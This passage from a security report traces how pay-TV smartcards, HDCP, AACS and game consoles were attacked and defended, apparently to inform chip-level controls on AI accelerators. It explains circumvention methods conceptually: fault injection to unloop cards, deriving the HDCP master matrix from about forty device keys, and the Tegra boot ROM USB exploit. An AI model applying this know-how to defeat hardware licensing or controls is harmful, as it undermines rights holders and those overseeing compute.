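The messages also carried commands addressed to particular cards. BSkyB could switch a card off or on, or remove only the film channels. A viewer who stopped paying kept the card, but it no longer produced control words. Pirates sold a device that sat between the card and the decoder and blocked the switch-off command. BSkyB could not detect this, because a satellite signal travels in one direction. The American broadcaster DirecTV had a telephone line to its receivers, but the line carried only billing information. A company spokesman told Keough, in *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft*, that DirecTV could not tell whether a viewer was using a hacked card.

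VideoCrypt included a test for fake cards. Each genuine card had a number V and a secret S such that S² = V mod N, where N is a public constant. The card picked a random R and sent X = R² mod N. The decoder then requested either R or R·S mod N and checked the answer by squaring it. If X was new each time, a card without S could prepare a valid answer to one of these requests but not both. But the decoder had no memory, so it could not detect a repeated X. According to Kuhn, a pirate card could reuse one X and its two answers, copied from any genuine card. In any case, the first decoders did not reject cards that failed the test.

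### Laboratories, dealers and repairers

McCormac (1996), who wrote for the piracy newsletter Hack Watch News, described how a break spread. Professionals reverse-engineered the card and built an emulator, a device that behaves like the card. Other people sometimes extracted the emulator's code and passed it to hobbyists. Only the professionals paid the full cost of identifying the attack. By the time of the lawsuits described below, hacking a smartcard was no longer a garage activity and took sophisticated laboratory equipment and lots of money, a British security consultant told Dawn's *media giants fight over cable theft charges*.

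Kuhn expected pirates to reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they saw a chance of a million dollars' profit. Keough reports that hacked DirecTV cards sold for $150 to $300, so about 5,000 sales would bring in a million dollars before expenses.

Much of the trade in hacked DirecTV cards ran through Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate. Hack Watch News (1995) reported that there might already be 100,000 DirecTV dishes in the country. Selling hacked cards there was not a crime, according to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards*. Police and customs officers in the United States and Canada arrested 60 people in November 1996, but Chenoweth (2002) reported in *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* that convictions were hard to get because Canadian courts found that Canadians could legally pirate a signal nobody was allowed to sell them.

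Customers then needed continuing service because DirecTV kept disabling their cards. In a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Satellite TV Hacker Tells His Story*, software engineer Christopher Tarnovsky said a dealer had offered him $20,000 to fix disabled cards. He did the work alongside a full-time job.

*DIRECTV, Inc. v. William Turner* (2006), a federal court judgment in Kansas, lists prices that one household customer paid between 2000 and 2003. He bought repair devices at $114 to $165 each and software support at $24 for three months and $69 for a year. He had joined a piracy website with more than 100,000 members, where people exchanged fixes for the latest countermeasures.

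### BSkyB's custom chip

A pirate card for BSkyB's channels sold for £99 in the early days. *Has DSS Been Hacked?*, a mid-1990s text, put the number of pirate VideoCrypt cards at 500,000 and claimed that they forced the broadcaster to issue its next card ten months early. The 500,000 figure comes from the hackers' side, so it is only a rough indication.

On the replacement 09 card, BSkyB changed the secret function completely and added a way to change the calculation by satellite. Some broadcast messages contained tiny commands that made the card jump to obscure places in its own program or read and write particular memory locations, and the result affected the control word. Genuine cards computed it correctly, but pirate cards with a different processor failed until their makers worked out the trick and issued an update. Kuhn judged that these changes worked for only a few days.

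The next version, the 10 card, added a custom chip to the microcontroller, the small general-purpose processor that earlier cards had relied on. Pirates now needed that chip or an equivalent as well as a copy of the software. According to one account, the card kept broadcasts almost free of piracy for at least six months, until pirate versions appeared in 1996. Pirates first used their own substitutes for the chip, and when those ran out they took chips from cards that BSkyB had switched off.

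Kuhn shows a version of this attack in which the pirate bypassed the card's microcontroller and connected an outside processor to the custom chip. The method needed simple tools, but each pirate card used up a genuine one. BSkyB had therefore made the attack harder to repeat as well as harder to find. How much this hindered pirates depended on the supply of old cards, which a broadcaster cannot collect again after posting them to millions of homes.

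### DirecTV's H card

DirecTV shipped its H card with receivers from late 1996 to early 1999. Pirates modified genuine H cards to open every channel, using only a programming device and software that anyone could find online. This made the attack almost as easy to repeat as a software attack, but each viewer still needed a genuine card.

Once DirecTV stopped shipping H cards, the existing ones became scarce. In November 2000 the customer in the Kansas case paid $335 for a receiver and dish with a "good h card", and $55.99 for a new receiver system whose description mentioned no card. The systems may have differed in other ways, but the card probably accounted for most of the price difference.

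The Register described how DirecTV fought piracy by reprogramming cards and receivers over satellite. The company first broadcast a program that looked for pirate code on H cards and damaged any card that had it. Pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then sent a few new bytes to the cards and simultaneously reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. To keep watching, pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again.

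DirecTV had repeated this 63 times by November 2000. By then the pirates had realised that the bytes formed a program, and they predicted that DirecTV could use it to disable their cards for good. DirecTV triggered the program on a Sunday in January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. It wrote an endless loop into an area of memory that accepts data only once, so nobody could overwrite it. DirecTV also changed the first eight bytes of each card to read "GAME OVER", according to Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*.

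The Register put the number of cards hit in the thousands, Coding Horror cited a reported 100,000, and Keough put it in the hundreds of thousands. A DirecTV spokesman would not confirm the strike at the time, but the pirates agreed that it had hit the vast majority of modified H cards.

The strike worked because pirate cards were useless without the broadcast, and DirecTV could reach them through that same broadcast. A maker cannot reach a chip this way if the chip works without regular messages from the maker.

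#### Reviving dead cards

DirecTV had used endless loops before, and dealers sold a remedy called an unlooper. It used a form of fault injection, briefly lowering the card's supply voltage so that the processor left the loop. Once someone had found a voltage drop that worked, customers could pay little more than a hundred dollars for a device that repeated it.

Traditional unloopers failed on most cards hit by the January strike. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* described the main workaround. The customer set up a dedicated PC to imitate the card and inserted an emulator board into the receiver. The damaged card sat in a separate reader, where the satellite signal could not reach it, and the software masked the card's damaged parts. Dealers also sold boot loaders, which got a damaged card past the loop. Pirates who already used a PC in place of a card reportedly escaped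 the strike.

Piracy therefore survived, but it became more expensive and awkward for each household. By Keough's figures, repairing a card could cost as much as buying one, another $150 to $300, and one estimate valued the stolen service at $50 a month. At those prices, a repair could cancel out the savings from three to six months of free viewing, so a strike every few months would have made piracy a poor deal even if every card could be repaired. Robert Mercer, a DirecTV spokesman, still called the countermeasures a short-term solution because the hackers always found a way around them.

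### Replacing every card

The lasting remedy was to post new cards and then stop broadcasting the messages that the old ones could decode. DirecTV went through several generations:

| Card | In receivers from | Pirate version | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| First card | 1994 | First sign of a saleable attack in September 1995 | Replaced by the H card |
| H | Late 1996 | About early 1997 | October 2002 |
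| HU | Early 1999 | On the grey market by January 2001 | April 2004 |

The piracy dates come from Hack Watch News and The Register. The H date is approximate because The Register wrote only that pirates had used hacked cards for four years. The retirement dates come from the Kansas court, which described them as the dates until which DirecTV issued each card. The court probably meant the end of support, since H cards had not shipped with receivers since 1999. The HU card resisted attack for about two years, much longer than the H card, but DirecTV kept it in service for about three years after hacked versions went on sale.

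In 2002, DirecTV began sending out a fourth generation of cards. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reported that the company planned to distribute more than 15 million in six months, and that an executive put the cost at "several tens of millions of dollars". Each card cost less than $10, before postage, printing and customer support. A total of $30 million to $90 million would work out to $2 to $6 per card. Its rival EchoStar, which ran the Dish Network, spent over $94 million on a similar swap, according to the Ninth Circuit's *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010). Next TV's *Judge Temporarily Halts Echostar-NDS Group Trial, Admonishes CEO* reported that EchoStar replaced more than nine million cards, which works out to about $10 each.

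An operator has to replace the cards of all its honest customers to cut off a few pirates. Keough cites an estimate that 500,000 people in the US and Canada were stealing satellite service when DirecTV and EchoStar together had 15 million subscribers. That is 30 paying subscribers for every pirate, so a full swap at $10 a card costs about $300 per pirate. If one pirate in three then subscribed at $50 a month, the operator would recover its money in about a year and a half, before programming costs. It would never recover the money if the pirates had a new card within a few months.

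Kuhn proposed a cheaper form of renewal, in which each card holds a different selection of keys from a common pool. He calculated that if attackers opened 20 cards, an operator could recover by replacing 0.08% of the genuine ones.

By 2008 satellite piracy had greatly diminished from its peak seven to ten years earlier, according to *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* (Zetter, 2008). The new cards probably caused much of the decline, but their effect is hard to isolate because DirecTV had also raided distributors, used their customer lists to find individual viewers, and sued more than a hundred of them in a single year.

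### The lawsuits against NDS

NDS, a News Corporation subsidiary, made smartcards for BSkyB and supplied DirecTV's until 2002. It ran a laboratory in Haifa, Israel, and hired hackers to test its own and competitors' products. Two broadcasters accused it of breaking a rival's card and letting pirates get the result.

Canal+, the French pay-television group, sued NDS in March 2002, claiming that NDS had extracted the code from Canal+ cards in Haifa and arranged for its publication on DR7.com, a Canadian piracy website. The file appeared there on 26 March 1999. By late that year, cheap counterfeit cards were widespread in Italy, where Canal+ controlled the satellite service Telepiù. Leonard (2003), in *Satellite Espionage?*, reported that Telepiù's pre-tax losses grew from $187 million in 1999 to $255 million in 2000. Canal+ put its damages above $1 billion. Its main witness was Oliver Kommerling,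 a chip specialist who had helped set up the Haifa laboratory. He swore that he had seen a summary of the code there and later recognised it as the posted file.

NDS called the charges "outrageous and baseless", as Next TV's *Canal Plus* reported, and told the court that an inept competitor was trying to shift the blame. No court decided the matter, because Canal+ withdrew its suit as part of a deal in which News Corporation agreed to buy Telepiù. TVTechnology's *Canal+ litigation against NDS terminated* reported a dismissal "with prejudice", which means Canal+ cannot bring the same claims again.

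EchoStar sued in 2003 over a similar posting of December 2000, and its case went to a jury in 2008. EchoStar sought about $185 million in actual damages and lost profits, $823 million of NDS's gains and $1 billion in statutory damages. NDS engineers confirmed in court that they had found the weakness in EchoStar's cards. NDS denied causing the piracy, and its lawyers argued that descriptions of the weaknesses had been online since 1998. Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty* quoted one lawyer saying that EchoStar "just wants someone to pay for their card swap". Much of the evidence came from known pirates who had become paid consultants for one side or the other, and the judge said this troubled him.

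The jury found for NDS on the copyright-circumvention and racketeering claims but against it under the Communications Act and the California Penal Code. The final judgment, *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2012), awarded EchoStar $1,500 in statutory damages, $137.07 in trebled actual damages and $284.94 in restitution, and banned NDS from intercepting EchoStar's signal. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the jury had rejected the claim that NDS was responsible for the posting. NDS was liable for one test, in which it had intercepted EchoStar's signal without permission while trying out a piracy method. The appeal court treated NDS as the winner and awarded it $17.9 million in legal fees. EchoStar paid $18.95 million in March 2012 (Forrester, 2012, *EchoStar pays up on NDS 2003 legal claim*).

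The verdict did not settle who published the code. But even by NDS's account, a competitor's laboratory had done the expensive work of finding the weakness with no plan to sell pirate cards. A chip maker that estimates the chance of a break from the profits of piracy will miss such attackers. According to Canal+, pirates in Italy needed only about nine months to turn the published file into large numbers of counterfeit cards.

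### Card sharing

Card sharing lets one subscriber's card serve many viewers without anyone having to break a card. Because all cards on a channel give the same answer, the card does no more work for a thousand viewers of that channel than for one.

When Kuhn wrote, sharing control words in real time had long been proposed but was not yet done, although it would have needed only 60 bits every 2.5 seconds. Sharing them after the broadcast was already common. The owner of a genuine card recorded the control words for one programme, such as an episode of Star Trek, and published them on a web page. Other people videotaped the scrambled broadcast, downloaded the file and played the tape through their decoder, while a PC supplied the control words in place of a card. *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* describes a program that does this. The 1996 version contained none of the cards'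 secret functions, because recording and replaying control words did not require them.

Faster internet connections made it practical to share control words in real time, and the practice grew into the industry that Witteman described. Stronger chips do little to stop it, because a card's owner can publish its output even if the card has a unique key and withstands every physical attack. Identification takes almost no effort, and each new viewer uses only a little of the sharer's bandwidth. Unlike the copied films that Biddle and colleagues considered, a control word is useful for only a few seconds, so the sharer has to keep sending new ones.

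Every viewer who relies on shared control words depends on a card that the broadcaster can switch off once the card is identified. Kuhn noted that a broadcaster might hide a mark in the control-word files that identifies the card they came from, and that sharers could respond by comparing the output of several cards and publishing the majority answer. Another defence is for each card to encrypt its control words for one receiver, so that no other receiver can use them. An attacker would then have to extract the control words from the receiver or break the card.

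## HDCP and AACS copy-protection keys

Pay-television cards shared one secret, but the film and electronics industries later built two systems that gave devices different keys and let an authority cancel stolen ones. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between devices such as a disc player and a television. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts the films on Blu-ray discs and on HD DVD, a discontinued rival format. HDCP failed completely because anyone with enough device keys could calculate all the others. The AACS authority could stop a compromised player from playing new discs, but attackers usually had another key ready.

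### How two HDCP devices agree on a key

A player and a television that have not previously been connected must agree on an encryption key without contacting a server. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) specifies a scheme in which each device has a private key of 40 secret numbers and a public selection of 20 of the 40 positions. The devices exchange selections, and each adds up the numbers in its own private key at the positions in the other's selection. Both get the same total, which becomes their shared key.

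*Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a small example in which each private key has four numbers and each selection picks two positions.

| Device | Selection | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 and 2 | 26, 19, 12, 7 |
| Bob | 2 and 4 | 13, 13, 22, 5 |
| Charlie | 1 and 3 | 22, 16, 5, 19 |
| Diane | 2 and 3 | 10, 21, 11, 14 |

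Alice adds her second and fourth numbers, 19 + 7, and gets 26. Bob adds his first and second, 13 + 13, and also gets 26. The totals match because the authority makes every private key from one secret grid of numbers, the master matrix. The matrix behind these four keys is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
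| Row 4 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

Alice's key is row 1 plus row 2, and Bob's is row 2 plus row 4. In the handshake, both get the sum of the four cells where Alice's rows cross Bob's columns, 7 + 6 + 12 + 1 = 26.

### Recovering the master matrix

Suppose the owners of these four devices extract their private keys and pool them. Alice's key plus Charlie's minus Diane's is (row 1 + row 2) + (row 1 + row 3) − (row 2 + row 3), or twice row 1. Halving the result, 38, 14, 6, 12, gives row 1. Alice's key minus row 1 is row 2, Charlie's key minus row 1 is row 3, and Bob's key minus row 2 is row 4.

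They can now calculate any other device's private key from its public selection, without opening the device. For example, a fifth device that selects positions 1 and 4 must hold the private key 25, 8, 16, 10.

The real matrix has 40 rows, so an attacker needs about 40 keys. In November 2001, *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, showed that a desktop computer could recover the matrix from those keys in seconds. Because some keys repeat information found in others, 40 random devices were enough in 30% of the paper's simulations, and 50 devices in 99.9%. Devices announce their selections freely, so an attacker can check that a set will work before extracting any private keys.

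Licensed manufacturers could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each. At that rate, forty pairs would cost $64, and one dishonest employee could have supplied them.

HDCP players had to refuse any display whose selection was on a blacklist, but someone with the master matrix can make new keys that are not listed. Crosby and colleagues also described a fake display that repeats the player's own selection back to it and calculates the matching private key on the spot. Blacklisting cannot stop this display because it has no fixed identity.

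Crosby and his co-authors considered having the authority sign each genuine key selection vector. Signatures would prevent attackers from inventing new devices, but attackers could still eavesdrop on existing devices or copy them. In an earlier note, Crosby suggested issuing no more than 39 keys in total, or replacing the linear arithmetic.

The designers had chosen simple addition to keep the circuit below 10,000 logic gates. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would need fewer than 30,000 gates. The extra gates mattered in cheap video chips around 2000, but they would be negligible in an AI accelerator with tens of billions of transistors.

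The industry kept the design, and Hollywood was relying on HDCP as much as it had five years earlier, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006).

### The master key appears online

In September 2010, somebody posted the complete matrix on Pastebin, a text-sharing site. Forno (2010) forwarded it to a security mailing list on 14 September in *HDCP Master Key Leaked / Calculated?*. Intel confirmed that week that the matrix was genuine, but did not know who had posted it or how they had obtained it.

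*The Master Key*, a conference talk by segher and Wanda (2024), describes how the two hackers had obtained the HDCP master key fourteen years earlier. They found seven to nine key pairs in firmware updates. They considered getting more from Mac laptops, but could not easily extract the keys, so they turned to Nvidia graphics cards. Each card stored its own HDCP key in encrypted form, but the secrets protecting those keys were identical in every chip. Flaws in the chips' security processor exposed these secrets, and a colleague bought about 45 cards from an online shop for their keys. They later returned the cards for a refund at the then-current price and made a profit.

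The per-device keys therefore failed for two reasons. A fleet-wide secret made each card's key easy to extract, and the scheme's linearity let attackers compute every key from about fifty extracted ones. In the formula F + cN, the work on those cards belongs to the one-time cost F, because anyone who downloaded the matrix could then compute device keys without extracting any themselves. The attack worked only on a narrow range of older models, because Nvidia had already fixed the flaws in its next generation.

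The extracted keys did not determine every digit of the matrix. segher filled the gaps with random numbers to hide the sources, so the authority could not tell which devices had leaked.

Using the matrix still took some hardware. A DVD crack could run as an ordinary program, but decrypting HDCP video means intercepting a fast signal, and *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier on Security, 2010) quoted a prediction that black-market hardware was the more likely threat. In 2011, researchers at Ruhr University in Germany decrypted HDCP video in real time with $250 of commercial equipment, according to *Germans crack hdcp* (Sottek, 2011). Sottek added that pirates already had easier ways to get high-definition video.

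HDCP stayed in use despite the leak. TechSpot reported that Intel pointed to several hundred licensees, a large installed base and the legal remedies against anyone selling a circumvention device. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called the system a "dead letter" for security but expected little change for consumers, since electronics makers would probably keep taking licences. A redesigned protocol, HDCP 2, did not fix devices that used only the old one.

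### How AACS excludes a player

An AACS disc carries a header called the media key block, which holds several copies of a secret called the media key. Each copy is encrypted under a different key. A player that can decrypt any one copy can go on to decrypt the film. To exclude a player, the authority issues a new block for future discs, in which that player's keys cannot decrypt any of the copies.

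There may be millions of players, so the authority cannot encrypt a copy for each one. AACS instead arranges the players in a tree, using a method that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech proposed in 2001.

In an example with eight players, numbered 1 to 8, the players form pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8), and the pairs form two groups of four. Each player, pair and group has a key. Anyone who holds the key of a pair or group can calculate the keys of everything inside it, but not the key of any larger group it belongs to. Player 3 never receives its own key or the key of its pair or group. It receives the keys of player 4, pair 1–2 and group 5–8, from which it can calculate the key of every individual player except itself.

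Key 3 is therefore the key that every player except player 3 can calculate. If attackers break player 3, the authority encrypts the media key under key 3 on all new discs, and the other seven players can still play them.

Excluding players 3 and 6 takes two copies, one for group 1–4 except 3 and one for group 5–8 except 6. Each of these smaller groups needs its own set of keys, built in the same way, so every player holds a few more keys. According to slides from a 2007 Electronic Frontier Foundation talk, published by the German hacker association CCC, excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 copies and about 1.25r on average. A thousand broken players therefore add about 1,250 entries to a disc that holds billions of bytes. In a tree of about four million players, each player stores 253 keys.

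The new block does not protect discs already sold. Their headers are pressed into the plastic, so the stolen keys will always open them. An excluded player can also still play its owner's old discs.

### Leaks and revocations

The first AACS discs went on sale in April 2006. In December a hacker called muslix64 published a program that decrypted individual HD DVDs when supplied with their keys, which anyone could find in a computer's memory while a software player was running. In February 2007 another hacker, arnezami, found a processing key, which opens one of the copies in the header. Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) reported that this key opened every disc released so far. The authority had not yet excluded anyone, so all the discs used the same block.

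On 16 April, the licensing authority, AACS LA, announced in its *Response to Reports of Attacks on AACS Technology* (2007) that it was expiring the keys of the affected software players. Users of those players had to install an online update to play new films. The first discs with the new block were due in shops on 22 May, three months after the first player key leaked. SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, could already decrypt them on 17 May.

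Later rounds followed the same pattern.

| Key block | First discs | Opened | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | April 2006 | February 2007 | About ten months |
| Version 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | None |
| Version 4 | Autumn 2007 | 30 October 2007 | Weeks at most |
| Version 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | Five days |
| Version 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| Version 9 | Early September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About six months |
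| Version 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | About six months |

AACS LA never used versions 2, 5 and 6. The longer intervals in the last two rows probably overstate how long AACS prevented copying. For versions 3 to 8, the table gives the dates on which SlySoft's customers could copy the discs. For versions 9 and 12, it gives the dates on which hobbyists announced on a public forum that they had succeeded, and SlySoft may have done so sooner.

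#### Why the authority was always late

Much of the delay was contractual. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), the authority had to give player manufacturers ninety days' notice before cancelling their keys, so that the manufacturers could update their products. Even without that clause, mastering and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks.

SlySoft took advantage of the delay. It had extracted a key from a second player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked all the leaked ones. An attacker can stockpile such keys and release them one at a time. If each revocation takes ninety days, four keys from four different players can keep new discs decryptable for about a year. By the end of 2007, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's speaker thought SlySoft was breaking new blocks faster than the authority could issue them.

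The authority also has to know which key the attacker is using before it can cancel it. *AACS and Processing Key* (Metzger, 2007) quotes Hal Finney's observation that a published processing key gives little indication of which player it came from, since many players can calculate it. The authority can find out if it has the attacker's program. A reader of Princeton CITP's blog suggested pressing a test disc that only half of the keys can open, checking whether the program still works, and halving the remaining set again. About 31 test discs would be enough for two billion possible sets of keys.

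*Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?* (Allen, 2007) quotes a model in which a studio earns its money during a film's release window, and each revocation starts the contest with attackers again. Under this model, a few weeks of protection for each film would justify AACS, but the table shows that it often failed to provide even that. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this mattered, because DVD sales had held up after DVD copy protection was cracked.

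### When separate keys contain a break

Giving every device different keys limits the damage from a break only if the keys are independent and someone can revoke the stolen ones. Keys are independent if an attacker who pools many stolen ones still cannot work out the rest. AACS keys meet this condition even though neighbouring players share many of them. In the example, attackers who pool all the keys from players 3 and 6 still cannot open a disc that excludes both. HDCP keys looked more separate because every device had a different set, but an attacker who pooled the keys from about forty devices could work out the rest. A chip designer therefore has to check how the factory generates the keys as well as whether they differ.

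Refusing a device works only while the device still needs something from the authority, as with DirecTV's strike on pirate cards. An excluded player cannot play films released later, and an AI chip that must renew its licence could be refused renewal.

The authority must also choose how many players to cancel. AACS allowed each hardware player its own set of keys, but readers of Princeton CITP's blog pointed out that an attacker who can open one unit can buy another of the same model. The authority can cancel the units one at a time, months behind the attacker, or cancel the whole model and anger its honest owners. With software players, it could only cancel a whole version, because all copies of a version apparently shared their keys.

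Refusing individual keys should hurt the owner of unlocked accelerators more than it hurt SlySoft. SlySoft needed only one working player key at a time, because that key opened every new film for all its customers. Someone who wants the computing power of 10,000 chips needs all 10,000 keys to stay accepted, and loses the use of one chip each time the authority refuses a key.

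## Game consoles: Nintendo Switch and Xbox One

Console makers, like pay-television companies, sell hardware to people who can take it apart at home. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), they sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games, so widespread piracy can threaten the whole business. They also want to decide who may publish for the console. sergioprado.blog's *Breaking the console* recounts that after the North American games market crashed in 1983, Nintendo put a lockout chip in its NES console and a matching one in every licensed cartridge. If the check between the two chips failed, the console restarted once a second.

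Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, relied on 512 bytes of secret start-up code hidden in one of its chips. Andrew Huang, a hardware hacker known as "bunnie", captured the code as it travelled from that chip to the processor. According to RET2 Systems (2023), he did this within three months of the launch and opened the console to other researchers. The code was the same across the fleet, so nobody had to capture it again.

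On the Nintendo Switch and the Xbox One, an attacker who has read the start-up code still cannot sign new software, because the maker keeps the signing key. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the game. The security of every later step therefore depends on the boot ROM.

### A flaw in every early Switch

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017 with Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor. The chip has a recovery mode that lets a factory use USB to revive a device that no longer starts. Recovery mode should accept only software signed by the manufacturer. But the boot ROM's USB code did not limit the length of some replies, and an attacker could use this flaw to run any program before the chip checked a signature. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, reported that the flaw probably affected every Tegra chip older than the T186.

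To use the attack on the Switch, an owner needed a computer, a USB cable and a way to put the console into recovery mode. fail0verflow, one of the hacker groups that found the flaw, reports in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that a piece of wire was enough to do this. The software was free and the owner didn't have to open the console. The attack gave full control of the console, including every cryptographic key on the chip, but it made no lasting change, so the owner had to repeat it every time the console started. It was close to a break-once-run-anywhere attack, although each console still took a few minutes and a piece of wire.

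Finding the flaw also took less effort than finding flaws in later consoles. Hackers showed the first attack on the Switch's start-up in January 2018, less than a year after the launch, according to a blog at EPITA, a French engineering school. The group fail0verflow said the bug was so obvious that several people had found it independently. It told Google, because Android devices also use Tegra chips, and gave it 90 days before publication. Someone else published the flaw two days before the 25 April deadline.

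Temkin, who belonged to another group called ReSwitched, had planned to wait until 15 June at the latest before publishing. A third group, Team Xecuter, had already announced that it would sell access to such an attack. Temkin argued that prompt publication was better for the public than leaving the knowledge with people who had an exploit to sell. Publication also made it harder for sellers to recover the cost of identifying the attack, because after April 2018 their customers could get it for free.

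The Switch attack also affected Nvidia's SHIELD TV, a video streaming box with the same processor. Only Nvidia's factories could sign the software needed to revive a dead SHIELD TV, but yifan.lu's *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (2022) describes using the attack to revive one without a signature. A company that buys a standard chip is therefore also exposed to attacks developed on other products that contain it.

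Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that Nintendo might still detect hacked consoles and bar them from online play, and that the games had their own encryption. Barring a console is a form of revocation that matters only to owners who want to play online. It also depends on detection, which fail0verflow thought impossible for software of the time if the owner kept Linux on a separate memory card and left the console's internal storage alone. Encrypting the games gives limited protection once attackers can extract all the keys on a console. Independent per-device keys would have kept one console's keys from opening the others, but every owner could still run the same free attack on their own console.

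### Anti-rollback fuses

Most flaws in a console are in software that the maker can update. The old version remains a problem, however, because it carries a genuine signature. Without a further check, an owner could reinstall it and use the old flaw again. Nintendo and Microsoft prevent this with anti-rollback fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. On the Switch, the procedure is roughly this:

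1. Nintendo gives each firmware version a number, which is how many burnt fuses that version expects. It raises the number when it wants to make older versions unusable.
2. When the owner installs an update and restarts, the new firmware burns fuses until the count matches its own number.
3. At every later start, the start-up software counts the burnt fuses before it loads the rest of the system.
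4. If the count is higher than the installed version expects, the console refuses to start.

The fuses make each repair permanent on consoles whose owners accept it. Suppose one version expects five burnt fuses and the next expects six. Running the newer version once leaves the console with six burnt fuses, so it can't return to the older version, even with a perfect copy of it. An owner who never updates keeps the old flaw but gives up new games and online services that require the update.

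The Switch's fuses did not protect against the flaw in its boot ROM. The software that counts them runs after the boot ROM has finished, and the 2018 attack takes control before that. An attacker can load start-up software that leaves out the check and then run any firmware version, even if a later update raises the fuse count.

Nintendo could not correct the boot ROM itself because of another fuse. Nvidia designed the chip to read small boot ROM patches, written at the factory, from fuses when it starts. At the end of production, the manufacturer burns one more fuse that locks the chip's configuration, and Temkin found that this also blocks access to the patch area. She proposed no solution for consoles already in people's homes. In comments reported by Kotaku Australia, she explained that the lock was still a sensible choice because if a maker could patch the boot ROM after sale, anyone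 with a powerful enough exploit could write patches too.

### Modification chips for later consoles

Nintendo could fix the USB flaw only in consoles it had not yet built. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws* (2021), a list kept by hackers, has a column for the hardware revision that fixed each flaw. Pirates could no longer hack the revised Switch with a USB cable, so they turned to modification chips, or mod chips. These small boards are soldered inside the console and inject faults every time it starts.

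The maker of the board searches once for a disturbance that works and stores the result in the board's program. To install the board, the customer still has to open the console and solder fine wires close to the processor. A careless installer can ruin the console. Many owners would have to pay a technician, whereas with the early consoles they only had to follow a guide.

This rough estimate of how much the revision changed uses assumed round numbers, not market prices. If the USB attack takes two minutes per console, one person can open 10,000 early consoles in about two months of working days. If fitting a board takes an hour, 10,000 revised consoles take between five and six person-years. At $100 for each board and its installation, the total cost is $1 million, compared with almost nothing for the USB attack.

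An extra $100 and the risk of ruining a console that sells for a few hundred dollars probably put off many casual pirates. The same $100 would hardly matter to the owner of a $30,000 accelerator. The usefulness of a hardware revision that forces the attacker to solder therefore depends mainly on the price of the device.

### Microsoft's cost target for the Xbox One

Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the Xbox One's security, explained its design in talks in 2019, six years after the console went on sale. According to 3mdeb's account of one talk, Microsoft trusted only the processor. Its circuits had features 28 nanometres wide, too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. Microsoft distrusted everything outside the processor because an owner could replace a part or connect equipment that imitates it. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, says this included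 all the data the processor reads from flash storage, the hard drive and working memory. The processor therefore decrypts a game and encrypts it again, under a different key, before putting it into memory.

The designers accepted that some invasive attacks would get past almost any defence, and assumed that pirates would not spend thousands of dollars on the tools. They aimed to make hacking a console cost its owner more than the price of ten games, or about $600. This target applies to the average cost per device, F/N + c, so the first attacker may spend any amount as long as each later customer has to pay more than the hack is worth.

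Fleet-wide secrets threaten that aim, and the Xbox One did not avoid them entirely. 3mdeb mentions a global key that the console needs for its first start-up program and that also has a role in decrypting games. The chip can use this key only while the boot ROM is running and then locks it until the next start, so someone who breaks into a game or the operating system cannot use it. Later stages likewise get only the keys they need.

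Microsoft also planned for breaks in those later stages. According to the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's 2026 conference talk, in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys change from one system version to the next, so breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt later updates and games. Pay-television companies renewed their security in a similar way by issuing new cards. Microsoft could renew every part except the boot ROM, and could do so over the internet.

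Chen also described a successful laboratory attack, though 3mdeb gives few details. A group bought several consoles, removed the chip's layers one at a time to map the circuits, and worked out where to drill to disable the protection. In his abstract of the same year, Chen said that hackers had been unable to crack the console to enable piracy or cheating. The two statements can both be true because drilling into every processor would cost each owner far more than $600, so by Microsoft's own measure the console's security had not failed.

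### The Bliss attack of 2026

OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”, Has Finally* quotes Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating-system security, who called the Xbox One "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". At the RE//verse conference in early 2026, Gaasedelen showed how to break the console's boot ROM with an attack he named Bliss.

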